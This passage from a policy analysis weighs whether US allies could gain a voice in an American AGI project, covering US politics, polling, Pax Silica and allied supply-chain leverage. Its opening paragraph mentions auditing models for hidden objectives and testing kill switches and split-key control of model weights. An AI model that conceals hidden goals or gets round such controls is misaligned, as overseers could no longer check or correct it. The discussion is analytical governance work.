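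Checking a model's loyalties is the least developed part of keeping the United States to the agreement. It is encouraging that the best-equipped auditors in Anthropic's experiment succeeded, but nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden objective. An ally should therefore inspect the model's rules regularly rather than treat them as a guarantee.

Allies could test most of these devices now on an old model whose theft would do little harm. Britain and the United States could encrypt it, split the key with Japan, and run it in one British and one American data centre for six months. Each government's hackers would try to copy the weights from the machines on their own territory. The three governments would practise refusing a key, replacing a lost one and shutting down a site. If the American team copied the weights within a week, the allies would know not to concede much to get split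 keys in the real agreement.

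## American political resistance and what might answer it

Kill switches and split keys can restrain the United States only if Americans agree to install them. The president would have to propose sharing control, and Congress would have to pay for the project and pass the laws it needs. The security agencies could obstruct the plan, the AI companies could sue, and voters could punish the politicians who supported it. These groups would object to different things.

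### What the administration wants

President Trump's stated aim is for the United States to win the AI race. The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 2025) describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI, and Trump has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" (quoted in Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). A president who sees AI this way would probably regard an allied vote as giving away part of what the United States is trying to win.

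The order creating the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads, gives American companies detailed routes into federal supercomputers but offers foreign partners only a sentence about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate", as Sofi complained in March 2026. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists the first 24 partners, nearly all of them American. The one clear exception is Accenture, whose parent company is legally based in Ireland.

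Japan became the first foreign partner on 4 June 2026. Each government plans to contribute $500 million over five years if its legislature approves the money, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Eleven joint teams will use both countries' supercomputers to work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The signed statement lets each country's researchers get the same permissions as the other's domestic researchers, although officials were still discussing how to share important data, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026).

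Darío Gil, who runs the mission, said other partners would follow in 2026 and would be strong allies with democratic values. Decode39's *Italy among the key players in the Genesis mission?* quotes him as expecting "a limited number". No second country appears to have joined by the start of December. So the administration will share research and computing time with an ally that matches its money, but the deal gives Japan no say over American frontier models.

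The Genesis Mission may also become harder to open to allies. In July it grew to 20 federal agencies, and its new tasks include speeding up the design of weapons components. The Pentagon expects to commit more than $1.3 billion next financial year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Pentagon's AI strategy, as quoted by Sofi, refers to using allies' "capabilities and insights" for collective defence. This is friendlier than excluding allies, but it treats them as suppliers.

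### Taxpayers and Congress

Senators could fairly ask what Americans would get for their money. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI proposes free equity for countries in good standing, which would raise the cost to the US of a $1 trillion project from $520 billion to about $578 billion. Opponents would call the extra $58 billion, or about $170 per American, foreign aid.

Opponents could also object to where the money goes. Half of the computing power would be abroad, so if the full $1 trillion went on data centres, $500 billion would be spent on foreign sites, while the eight allied founders would have paid only $167 billion. Much of the spending would come back to American chip designers, but that is harder to explain to voters.

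Congress has already shown some interest in putting American buyers first. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill with a clause, known as the GAIN AI Act, that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". Congress dropped the clause from the final law that December. The clause was aimed at adversaries, so it is weak evidence of how Congress would view sharing with Britain or Japan, but a chip shortage could easily lead to a broader version. If Washington took stakes in AI companies, as Trump has considered, politicians would soon want to pay the dividends to Americans, as Alaska does with some of its oil money.

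Until January 2029, a binding arrangement has to be one that Trump would sign. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections, and they are more likely than Republicans to favour working with allies. But Trump can veto bills, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses.

### What voters say

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition with China, asked Americans directly whether to develop AI alone or with allies. Of the adults surveyed, 42% wanted the United States to advance AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% independently, according to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Among Democrats, 58% chose the broad coalition, compared with 30% of Republicans, and 19% of Republicans preferred to work alone.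 The survey ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* on Longterm Wiki, a machine-checked reference site.

The answers are encouraging for allies, but the question mentioned no tradeoffs, and "partnership" could mean anything from a shared laboratory to a joint press conference. Republican support falls when a question mentions a tradeoff. In June 2025, 60% of Americans said that the United States should make international decisions with its allies even if Washington might have to compromise, but only 38% of Republicans agreed, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025). That question covered foreign policy in general, and support for an allied veto over an American AI model would probably be lower in both parties.

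Voters also want the United States to lead in AI. In the Pew survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give one of the top two answers (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30. A proposal to bring in allies would fit most of these answers if it promised to keep America in the lead, but not if it presented allied control as a way to slow America down.

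Delay, however, seems to worry politicians more than voters. In the Gallup poll, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted to develop it as fast as possible. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation even when warned that China might take the lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). But these respondents were choosing American rules, and they might feel differently if a German vote caused the delay.

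Distrust of international bodies is harder to measure. The administration withdrew from many international agreements in January 2026, and many of its supporters would presumably dislike joining a new body. But the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, found international scientific organisations among the most popular choices to guide advanced AI. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so its questions may have encouraged answers that favour its position.

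American opinion of particular allies can also shift. AP-NORC (2026) found that 49% of Americans called Canada a close ally in February 2026, down from 62% in September 2023. Canada is one of the founding countries in Forethought's proposal, and a senator might find it easier to defend sharing power with "our allies" than with a named country during a trade dispute.

### Companies and agencies

AI companies own their models, so a project that took over the models would have to pay for them. A president also can't seize a company just because he thinks the country needs it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman's takeover of the steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't given him that power.

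The companies would object most to losing their main business. Forethought's project would pay for larger training runs, which might satisfy the firm that won the contract. The other firms would need a licence to train their next large models, so they would have strong reason to lobby against the project.

The companies and the allies want much the same thing on access, since the June ban hurt both. Companies also give generously when the gift might win them users. Eleven have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The companies would probably support guaranteed allied access but oppose allied votes on releases.

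The security agencies would raise the risks of leaks and spying already discussed, and they would also want to be free to use the model in secret. Their objection matters more than public debate suggests, because a president can hardly sign an agreement that his intelligence chiefs say will let the model's weights be leaked or stolen. The US could admit allied evaluators to a civilian programme first, which would give the agencies a track record to judge them by.

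### The case to Americans

Supporters can make six main arguments to an American audience. They need different beliefs about how soon superintelligence might arrive.

| Argument | Evidence for it | Weak point | Does it assume superintelligence soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies share the cost | Korea and Japan are already paying | They are paying without votes | No |
| Chip supply becomes safer | Advanced chips need Dutch machines | Purchase contracts might be enough | No |
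| Allied talent joins | American laboratories rely on foreigners | Many come anyway | Partly |
| Markets grow | Allied governments buy American models | Companies sell abroad without a treaty | No |
| A larger lead allows caution | Voters say they favour caution | Members might use the lead to go faster | Yes |
| Allies help check a future president | Other governments don't answer to him | The current president has to sign | Mostly |

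Korea's investment in the US has weakened the cost-sharing argument, which looks like the easiest one to make for allied participation. In September 2026 Seoul agreed to pay for a $22.3 billion gas-fired power plant in Texas that will supply AI data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects* (2026). American developers will lead the work, and Korea expects to recover its money from electricity sales. The plant is part of a $200 billion investment commitment in a deal that also covered American tariffs. That commitment is larger than the $167 billion that all eight allies would pay for their share of Intelsat for AGI. A White House that can get this much money in exchange for lower tariffs has little reason to offer allies votes for it.

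The talent argument is also weaker than it sounds. In the Paulson Institute's study, at most a quarter of top researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees outside China and the United States, and that quarter includes graduates from India as well as from allied countries. Forethought expects foreign researchers to grow reluctant if they think they are helping one country dominate their own, and thinks an international project might also attract Americans who would avoid a purely government one. Both kinds of reluctance are plausible, but neither has been a visible problem for the companies so far.

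The argument for caution might justify a larger concession. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research. They write for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, so the idea has some support in Washington. But they also warn against new regulation that could concentrate power in a few companies, and a single project would have that effect.

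Forethought considers two scenarios. If American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity did, cost-sharing counts for more. If they think AI may improve itself explosively within a year or two, they should be willing to give up much more to manage it well. The author thinks the first scenario is more likely, but that the second is more likely to lead to an international project.

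The second scenario may help allies less than Forethought hopes. A president who expected superintelligence soon would have more reason to want allied chips, but also more reason to keep the result to himself. His choice would depend on whether he could get the chips some other way and whether he feared losing control of the AI more than he feared sharing it.

### Is there an equivalent to the Cold War motive?

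Intelsat got through Congress more easily than an AGI project would. The fight over the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 was about private profit. A group of liberal senators thought the bill gave AT&T technology that taxpayers had paid for, and they filibustered until the Senate voted to cut off debate for the first time since 1927. The Senate then passed the bill 66 to 11. Private investors funded COMSAT, so Congress didn't have to vote for a large foreign contribution, and the 1964 agreement with other governments never went to the Senate as a treaty.

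The government's own motive was prestige, which might motivate it again now. Pew found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in developing AI, while 12% think the United States is. The strongest evidence on model quality points the other way, but politicians respond to what voters believe. People in many middle-income countries, where Washington once hoped satellites would win goodwill, also trust China more than the United States.

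So far the administration has drawn a different lesson from the competition. Its AI Action Plan aims, in the House Republican Policy Committee's summary, to "lead in international AI diplomacy and security", which suggests it wants partners to use American technology and follow American policy. Gaining that kind of prestige requires giving partners generous access and reliable service. The pursuit of prestige could extend to giving them votes at Intelsat, where being outvoted did Washington little harm, but being outvoted on AGI could harm it greatly.

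A serious accident might create a stronger motive to include allies, since it would make caution popular and make a purely national project look reckless. It could equally lead Congress to exclude foreigners, as the Commerce Department did in June. Politicians in a hurry tend to use whatever is ready, so supporters would need a finished draft before the accident.

### What would make a proposal easier to pass

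| Choice | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Allied rights | Guaranteed access and testing | Votes on releases or military use |
| Money | Each country pays for its own work | Congress pays into a common fund |
| Benefits for outsiders | Cheap use of the models | Free equity |
| Companies | A voluntary contract | A ban on training outside the project |
| Legal form | Extending an American programme | A new international organisation |
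| Timing of limits | They start at an agreed future point | They start at once |

Most of the politically easier choices also give allies less, so a designer should focus political effort on the few harder ones that matter. The designer could drop the free equity first. That would reduce the American share of the cost to 52%, and poorer countries could still benefit from cheap models.

Sofi's proposal would be a realistic first step. The Genesis order lets American companies use federal laboratories under standard research agreements, and he wants Congress to extend those agreements to Britain and Australia. Congress could also let allied testing institutes examine any model trained partly on allied data or machines. The Energy Department would keep control, and the allies would gain a right their ministers could cite.

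Stronger allied rights could take effect only after a trigger, such as a training run 100 times larger than any so far. A senator who thinks AGI is decades away gives up little by agreeing to allied votes on those terms, and a senator who expects AGI soon may want allies to have a vote. This is probably the best way to win support from people who disagree about when AGI will arrive, although Congress could repeal the clause as the trigger approached and members better understood what they had promised.

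## Whether allied governments would accept a junior role

Allied governments haven't had to say whether they would join an American AGI project as junior partners, because Washington hasn't invited them. The best evidence is what they signed in 2025 and 2026 under Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains. They accepted American leadership there in return for very little, but several were also investing in alternatives to American AI.

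### What members of Pax Silica have signed

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel founded Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 (Hudson Institute, 2026). The State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" (VOA, 2026), meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. It was presumably referring to Chinese minerals, but reliance on American AI has also fit this definition since the June ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models.

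Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India had joined Pax Silica by February. The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission joined in June, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to sign the same week, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The declaration had 25 signatories by August, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF.

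Also in June, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. In the official text, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support regulation that favours innovation, "plan" to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and "intend" to work together to expand access to computing power. None promises to supply anything by a particular date, and the statement has no clause on who decides when a company releases or withdraws a model.

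In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning all 35 countries that they couldn't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Officials didn't name China in the draft, but President Xi had launched a rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and Kazakhstan had joined both. Reuters couldn't establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the wording first. The draft shows that some officials wanted exclusive loyalty, even from countries that had only agreed to a "shared vision".

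The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November goes a little further. Its signatories, the first ten countries to join Pax Silica, agreed on which technologies and infrastructure to protect from theft and hostile control. The text, reprinted by Tulsa Today, lists software and knowledge among the sensitive technologies, so American officials could cite it when asking allies to help keep model weights away from rivals. Allies could cite only the preamble's reference to "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", which contains no commitment.

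Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, according to A News, citing the Financial Times. There appears to be no public report that they had signed by early December.

Members therefore have no say over American models, and they have gained few practical benefits so far. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay for the think tank ORF America, Bean finds "few tangible outcomes" beyond a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project on ports and customs in Panama. Investors from Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates may contribute to a fund. Bean supports the initiative, which makes this assessment more convincing.

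### What the allies have said and done

Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed at the start and again in November, five months after the June ban. Britain signed in November even though it had failed to get an exemption from the ban. Japan has gone furthest. Just before the founding summit, Tokyo and Washington called their economic cooperation "an indispensable part of our Alliance cooperation" in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan later agreed to match American money in the Genesis Mission. But because the text the four governments signed is non-binding, their signatures don't show that any of them would accept a treaty that stopped its own companies from training large models.

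Canada attended the founding of Pax Silica as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, and doesn't appear to have joined since. When Prime Minister Mark Carney launched his AI strategy on 4 June, he warned that foreign companies could tilt the market against Canadian firms while Canada "lacks the leverage to push back", according to AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). The strategy calls for a coalition of democracies to pool research, talent, computing power and government purchasing.

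Canada has since taken several steps in that direction. In October it joined Europe's supercomputing network and bought a stake in the Toronto AI company Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Canadian officials have also suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate AI models internationally, modelled on the body that coordinates financial regulators. If the United States joined, the board could give Canada some influence over American models without making it a partner in building them.

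Germany is pursuing both routes. In February, Germany and Canada launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on outside technology, according to Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S*. Four months later, Germany joined Pax Silica. The German and Canadian governments also backed Cohere's purchase of the German company Aleph Alpha. The combined company is worth around $20 billion, according to Outlook India's *Mark Carney Warns Foreign AI Dependence Puts Canada's Sovereignty At Risk*.

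France has been the most hostile. It called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Global Times' *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in showing Europeans at odds with Washington, but it was citing Euronews, and President Macron's own statements are consistent with that account. In November he called for European AI companies to get computing power, capital and customers within Europe, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He and the Dutch prime minister convened European technology companies on 2 December. The leaders and companies signed a declaration on Europe's position in technology, which the Swedish government (Regeringskansliet) published as *Deklaration om att stärka Europas ställning som en ledande kraft inom teknik* (2026).

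The European Commission's position is between Germany's and France's. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June but stressed that the declaration isn't legally binding and won't interfere with EU decisions, according to Global Times. On 13 November, EU leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. A note for the meeting listed Europe's dependence on outsiders for computing power, advanced models, chips and cloud services, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

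European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said "tech sovereignty" would cost €500 billion or more, and that the EU was mobilising about €30 billion for seven very large AI data centres (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*). But the plan for those data centres was stalling when EU leaders met in Dublin (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*). The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

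### Did the June ban change their minds?

The ban seems to have hardened existing positions more than it created new ones. Canada and Germany had already formed their alliance in February. *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Commission and Canada published their sovereignty plans a day apart in early June. The ban came about a week later.

Governments also moved closer to Washington despite the ban. The Netherlands and the Commission joined Pax Silica in the last week of June, while the Commerce Department's order was still in force. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said membership offered opportunities for the economy and strengthened his country's trading position, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). He was in Washington partly to lobby against the Match Act, a bill that would let the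 US restrict ASML's sales to China. Membership gave him another forum to raise that dispute, which remained unsettled.

Governments may have read the ban as an accident. In *The Moonshot*, an essay written within days of the ban, Anton Leicht (2026) argues that American officials hadn't seriously considered its effect on allies. He concludes that a country Washington forgets about can lose access at any time, though an ally could also find it reassuring that nobody was trying to hurt it.

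### The alternatives to a junior role

An allied government's simplest alternative to a junior role is to keep paying for American models. The models are cheap and good, and the country accepts no treaty limits on what its own companies may build. The government could also buy shares in American AI companies, though these would provide income rather than access.

A joint frontier project without the United States would give its members far more independence. Researchers at Oxford published a blueprint for one in November 2025. Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has since estimated the cost at about $500 billion over four years, though he warns that his figures are rough.

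| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation for voters, industries and host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff, including about 150 senior researchers | $65 billion |
| Computing power until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Power supply and grid improvements | $13 billion |
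| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the most likely members. Together their economies produce very roughly $24 trillion a year, so the project would take about 0.5% of that each year. They could afford it, but it is far more than they are spending now. The EU's €30 billion for data centres is about a ninth of what Leicht would spend on chips and buildings alone.

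Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees and Washington could offer each of them a separate deal. He would rather start with a few committed members than lose some halfway. If each member independently had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, a group of three would have about a 28% chance of staying intact for four years, and a group of six about 8%. In practice one departure would probably encourage others, and the EU's own governments might disagree with one another.

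Leicht's choice of Australia is also open to question, since Australia has belonged to Pax Silica from the start and signed its November declaration. The EU and Canada would have to pay more or find another partner with space and energy for data centres if Australia did not join them.

The project would need American chips to get started. Leicht says members should threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington blocked the sales. They would be using their strongest bargaining tool to protect an AI system that didn't yet exist. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch if everything went well.

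An allied project without the United States would also have junior partners. Countries outside the core group could pay for guaranteed access but wouldn't get full votes. Even inside the core, Canada would account for only about a tenth of the members' combined economy, so a Canadian government would have to explain why following the EU was better than following the United States.

The remaining alternative is to lean towards China. Chinese companies publish the weights of many good models, which a government can run at home without joining anything. But Reuters reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, so a government that relied on them could lose its supply of new ones. An ally that joined China's organisation might also lose its place in Pax Silica. For a country with a US security treaty, Chinese models are more useful as a backup to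 US models than as a replacement for them.

How good each choice looks depends on how Washington behaves.

| Choice | Access stays open | Access stops for a few weeks | Washington keeps the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for American models | Best value | Services stop | Nothing to buy |
| Buy shares in American companies | Income | Income but no service | Perhaps large gains, still no service |
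| Fund a home-grown model some months behind | Expensive spare | Weaker service continues | Falls further behind |
| Joint frontier project | Very expensive duplicate | Service continues | Best substitute, if it works |
| Run Chinese open models | Cheap spare | Service continues | Depends on Beijing |
| Junior role in an American project | Access, plus a hearing or votes | Depends on promised notice | Good only if Washington keeps its promises |

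Leicht dismisses the idea of a home-grown model that stays a few months behind the best. He argues that such a model won't help if Washington withholds the best AI, and that a country is better off importing if it doesn't. This argument leaves out temporary losses of access. The June ban led to an 18-day shutdown, during which a weaker model that still worked would have been much better than none for a ministry or hospital. A home-grown model would also give a government an alternative if it joined the American project and later wanted to leave.

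### What would make the role tolerable at home

Ministers have to defend the arrangement to people who will never see a classified briefing. Jobs and investment are the easiest benefits to show. The Dutch minister talked about trade rather than influence over AI when he joined Pax Silica. A data centre that reserves computing time for local universities would be easier to defend than one that only uses local electricity. Leicht would spread his proposed project's sites across member countries partly for this reason, although that could raise costs.

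A visible vote helps allied governments defend a junior role at home, provided that it sometimes changes the outcome. Under Forethought's 52% rule for ordinary decisions, allied ministers could lose every vote in public, and opposition parties would soon notice. A few vetoes on subjects that voters understand, such as military use of a data centre in their own country, would be easier to defend than a small share of the votes on everything.

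The right to leave may matter most. Members of Pax Silica would lose almost nothing by leaving, which probably helps to explain why so many governments joined. Leaving an AGI project would be harder if members had to give up their own large training runs and contribute money that they couldn't get back. A government would still have the formal right to leave, but it would have no model of its own and no recent experience of building one. A more credible exit right would let a departing member keep its data centres and resume training at once.

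Other terms would make the same role look like dependence:

- **A demand for exclusivity.** The draft letter asked countries to give up other options before most of them had received anything.
- **Limits on domestic law.** Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, has promised to "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad. Europeans could easily take that as a reference to EU law.
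- **American control over allied companies.** The Match Act would apply to a Dutch company's sales even though the Netherlands is a partner.
- **Secret benefits.** If ministers can't describe what they gained, critics will assume that they gained nothing.

The next ban would be the main test of whether allied governments would accept a junior role. Under Pax Silica, a German minister questioned about it in parliament could point only to a shared vision. With a right to 30 days' notice, she could say when Washington had warned her, what she had objected to and how hospitals had used the time to switch systems. She would still be a junior partner, but she could show voters how the partnership had helped them.

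### The case for refusing and the case for joining

The first argument for refusing is that the United States is unreliable. Leicht thinks no economic incentive truly binds the present administration, so no ally can rely on American frontier AI. A junior partner would then be paying for something that the president could withdraw. It might also weaken its own AI companies by sending customers and researchers to the American project. Ding Chun of Fudan University made a related argument about Pax Silica to Global Times, saying that Europe might have to buy more American products and that Washington doesn't treat its allies as full equals. Global Times is a Chinese state outlet that wants Europe to stay out, but many Europeans who distrust Beijing would agree with him.

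Those who see no better offer can answer that staying out doesn't reduce the dependence. France's hospitals and companies would still need good AI, and France would have no more influence over American models than Germany does. Bean warns that many countries could be left behind, or turn to less secure AI, unless like-minded governments adopt policies that complement Washington's. To present joining at home, governments could use the argument of the Israeli official Erez Askal, who calls for "Collaborative Sovereignty" in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, meaning that countries protect their independence through alliances.

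Leicht is closer to this side than his plan suggests. He details the $500 billion project but predicts that governments won't carry it out. He expects them to manage their dependence through access deals, American investment and closer ties between their industries and foreign suppliers.

Allied governments would have a much stronger case for refusing a junior role if they had an affordable alternative. Canada's planned public supercomputer, for example, has a budget of $890 million, according to BetaKit, while Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, according to Leicht. Unless allied governments multiply their spending, refusing would leave them as customers without even a right to be heard.

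Allied governments would therefore probably accept, but their answers would differ. Japan, Britain, South Korea and Australia would probably join on modest terms, since they have followed Washington this far without votes. Germany and the Netherlands would probably join too, while continuing to fund European companies. Canada might insist on protection against trade pressure before providing money or sites. France is the most likely to refuse, and Forethought's list of founders doesn't include it anyway.

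The Commission is harder to predict. It could accept a political declaration on its own, but it would need the support of member governments, including France's, for anything that bound them. Those governments would be least likely to accept a ban on training large models outside the project, because it would apply to Mistral, the French company whose chief executive briefed EU leaders in Dublin.

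## What allies could realistically demand

If most allied governments would accept a junior role, the terms they could demand would depend on what they could refuse to supply and how long Washington would take to replace it. Allies have several things that an American AGI project would need, but most are awkward to use as threats because companies own them and Washington can retaliate.

### What the project needs from allies

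| What allies hold | How soon a refusal would hurt the US | Cost to the ally | Washington's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | A year or more | Sales, and perhaps access to American parts | Cut off the parts, or offer to drop new export rules |
| Japanese chip materials and tools | Months for materials, longer for tools | Sales across Asia | Tariffs, or a better research deal |
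| Korean memory chips | Probably months | Billions of dollars in profit | Buy more from Micron, or offer Seoul lower tariffs |
| Sites and power | Years | Lost investment | Build at home or in the Gulf |
| Researchers | Years | Anger among its own scientists | Offer them green cards |
| Capital | Months, if it hurt at all | Lost returns | Raise money elsewhere |
| Markets | Months | Worse AI for its own firms | Tariffs |

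ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines, sold 17 of them for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Buyers in the United States accounted for only 13% of ASML's machine sales, compared with 63% for Taiwan and South Korea. Because Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's best chips, a Dutch ban on sales to the United States would barely affect an AGI project for years. A ban that covered Taiwan would do far more damage, but it would also cut the supply of chips to everyone else, including the Netherlands.

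The Dutch could instead use the queue for ASML's machines as leverage. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that ASML won't be able to meet all the demand for its machines in 2027 or 2028, and that the first phase of its new site won't be finished until 2029. If the Dutch government got ASML to move American factories back in the queue, ASML would lose little money, because another customer would take the machines. The delay would slow American efforts to make advanced chips at home, so the United States would depend on its allies for longer.

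Japan's strongest position is in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a machine print a circuit. Three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu, have about 90% of the market for EUV photoresist, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*. Factories use photoresist constantly and can't store it for long, so a ban on it would hurt them sooner than a ban on machines. Japan also has important toolmakers, such as Tokyo Electron and Advantest.

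In 2019 Japan used chip materials as a weapon against another US ally, restricting exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, but Jang's *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'* reported that two years later the country still depended on Japanese materials. By then JSR had bought Inpria, an American photoresist company. That purchase gives Washington some control over one of the three suppliers.

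South Korea could probably do the most damage quickly. In the third quarter, Samsung and SK hynix had 67% of the market for DRAM, the main kind of working memory, and the American company Micron had 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). AI chips need stacks of fast DRAM called high-bandwidth memory. Washington could tell Micron to supply the AGI project first, but Micron couldn't replace both Korean companies for everyone else.

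Korean companies would have few other customers for their high-bandwidth memory. A Korean analyst expects Nvidia, Google and AMD to account for 88% of world demand in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. The companies could make more ordinary memory instead, which wouldn't necessarily be a bad business. In the second quarter, ordinary DRAM prices surged while high-bandwidth memory prices were lower than a year earlier, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026).

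The larger obstacle is that the companies have already promised much of their output. SK hynix has long-term contracts with 14 large customers covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to the German site Hardwareluxx (*SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden*, 2026). Seoul would have to make its companies break those contracts or attach conditions to their unsold output. ASML's customers are already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030, so The Hague could attach conditions before those orders become contracts.

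Sites and power give allies less leverage. In *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Egan (2025) argues that permits and energy supply could hold back American data centres, and that Britain and Australia could help as trusted hosts. But she also describes an American deal for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Forethought thinks power is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries. An ally with a site ready now can get good terms for it, but can't stop the project by withholding it.

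The other three levers are weaker still. An ally could forbid its citizens to work on American AI, but many would stay in California and apply for citizenship. Allies could withhold investment, but American companies can find other investors, and Korea has already promised its $200 billion. Closing allied markets to American AI companies would hurt those companies within months and give them a reason to lobby Washington, but it would leave allied firms with worse tools than their American competitors. EU countries would also have to act together, because the EU runs their trade policy.

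### Why the biggest threats aren't credible today

Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, supply China instead, or build a rival AGI. It admits that many of its suggestions look very unlikely now.

The talks over ASML between 2022 and 2024 are useful evidence about the first of these. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China the best of its older (DUV) machines. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former officials from both governments. The Dutch did as Washington asked, though they got some extra time, and the Americans restricted their own toolmakers first. None of the American officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation had stopped Washington from simply imposing the rules. It held back mainly because the Biden administration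 valued its alliances.

Washington could retaliate severely because ASML depends on American technology. A San Diego subsidiary makes the light source for ASML's EUV machines, which ASML builds under a licence from the US Energy Department. American law also lets the government control foreign goods made with American technology. Dylan concludes that an ally has real leverage only if the United States can't easily replace what it holds, would lose more than the ally from a cutoff, and couldn't force the ally to give in by retaliating. The first is the only condition ASML clearly meets.

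This is one case, told by former officials, and the dispute was about sales to China. A government that thought it was about to lose its independence to an American AGI might take much bigger risks. But Dutch behaviour in 2026 has been cautious too. The Match Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to copy American rules on selling chip tools to China before Washington could impose them. It would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. Its finance chief says a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, but there is no public sign that it has threatened to withhold anything from American customers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that critics at home think the government has given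 in to pressure from Washington for years.

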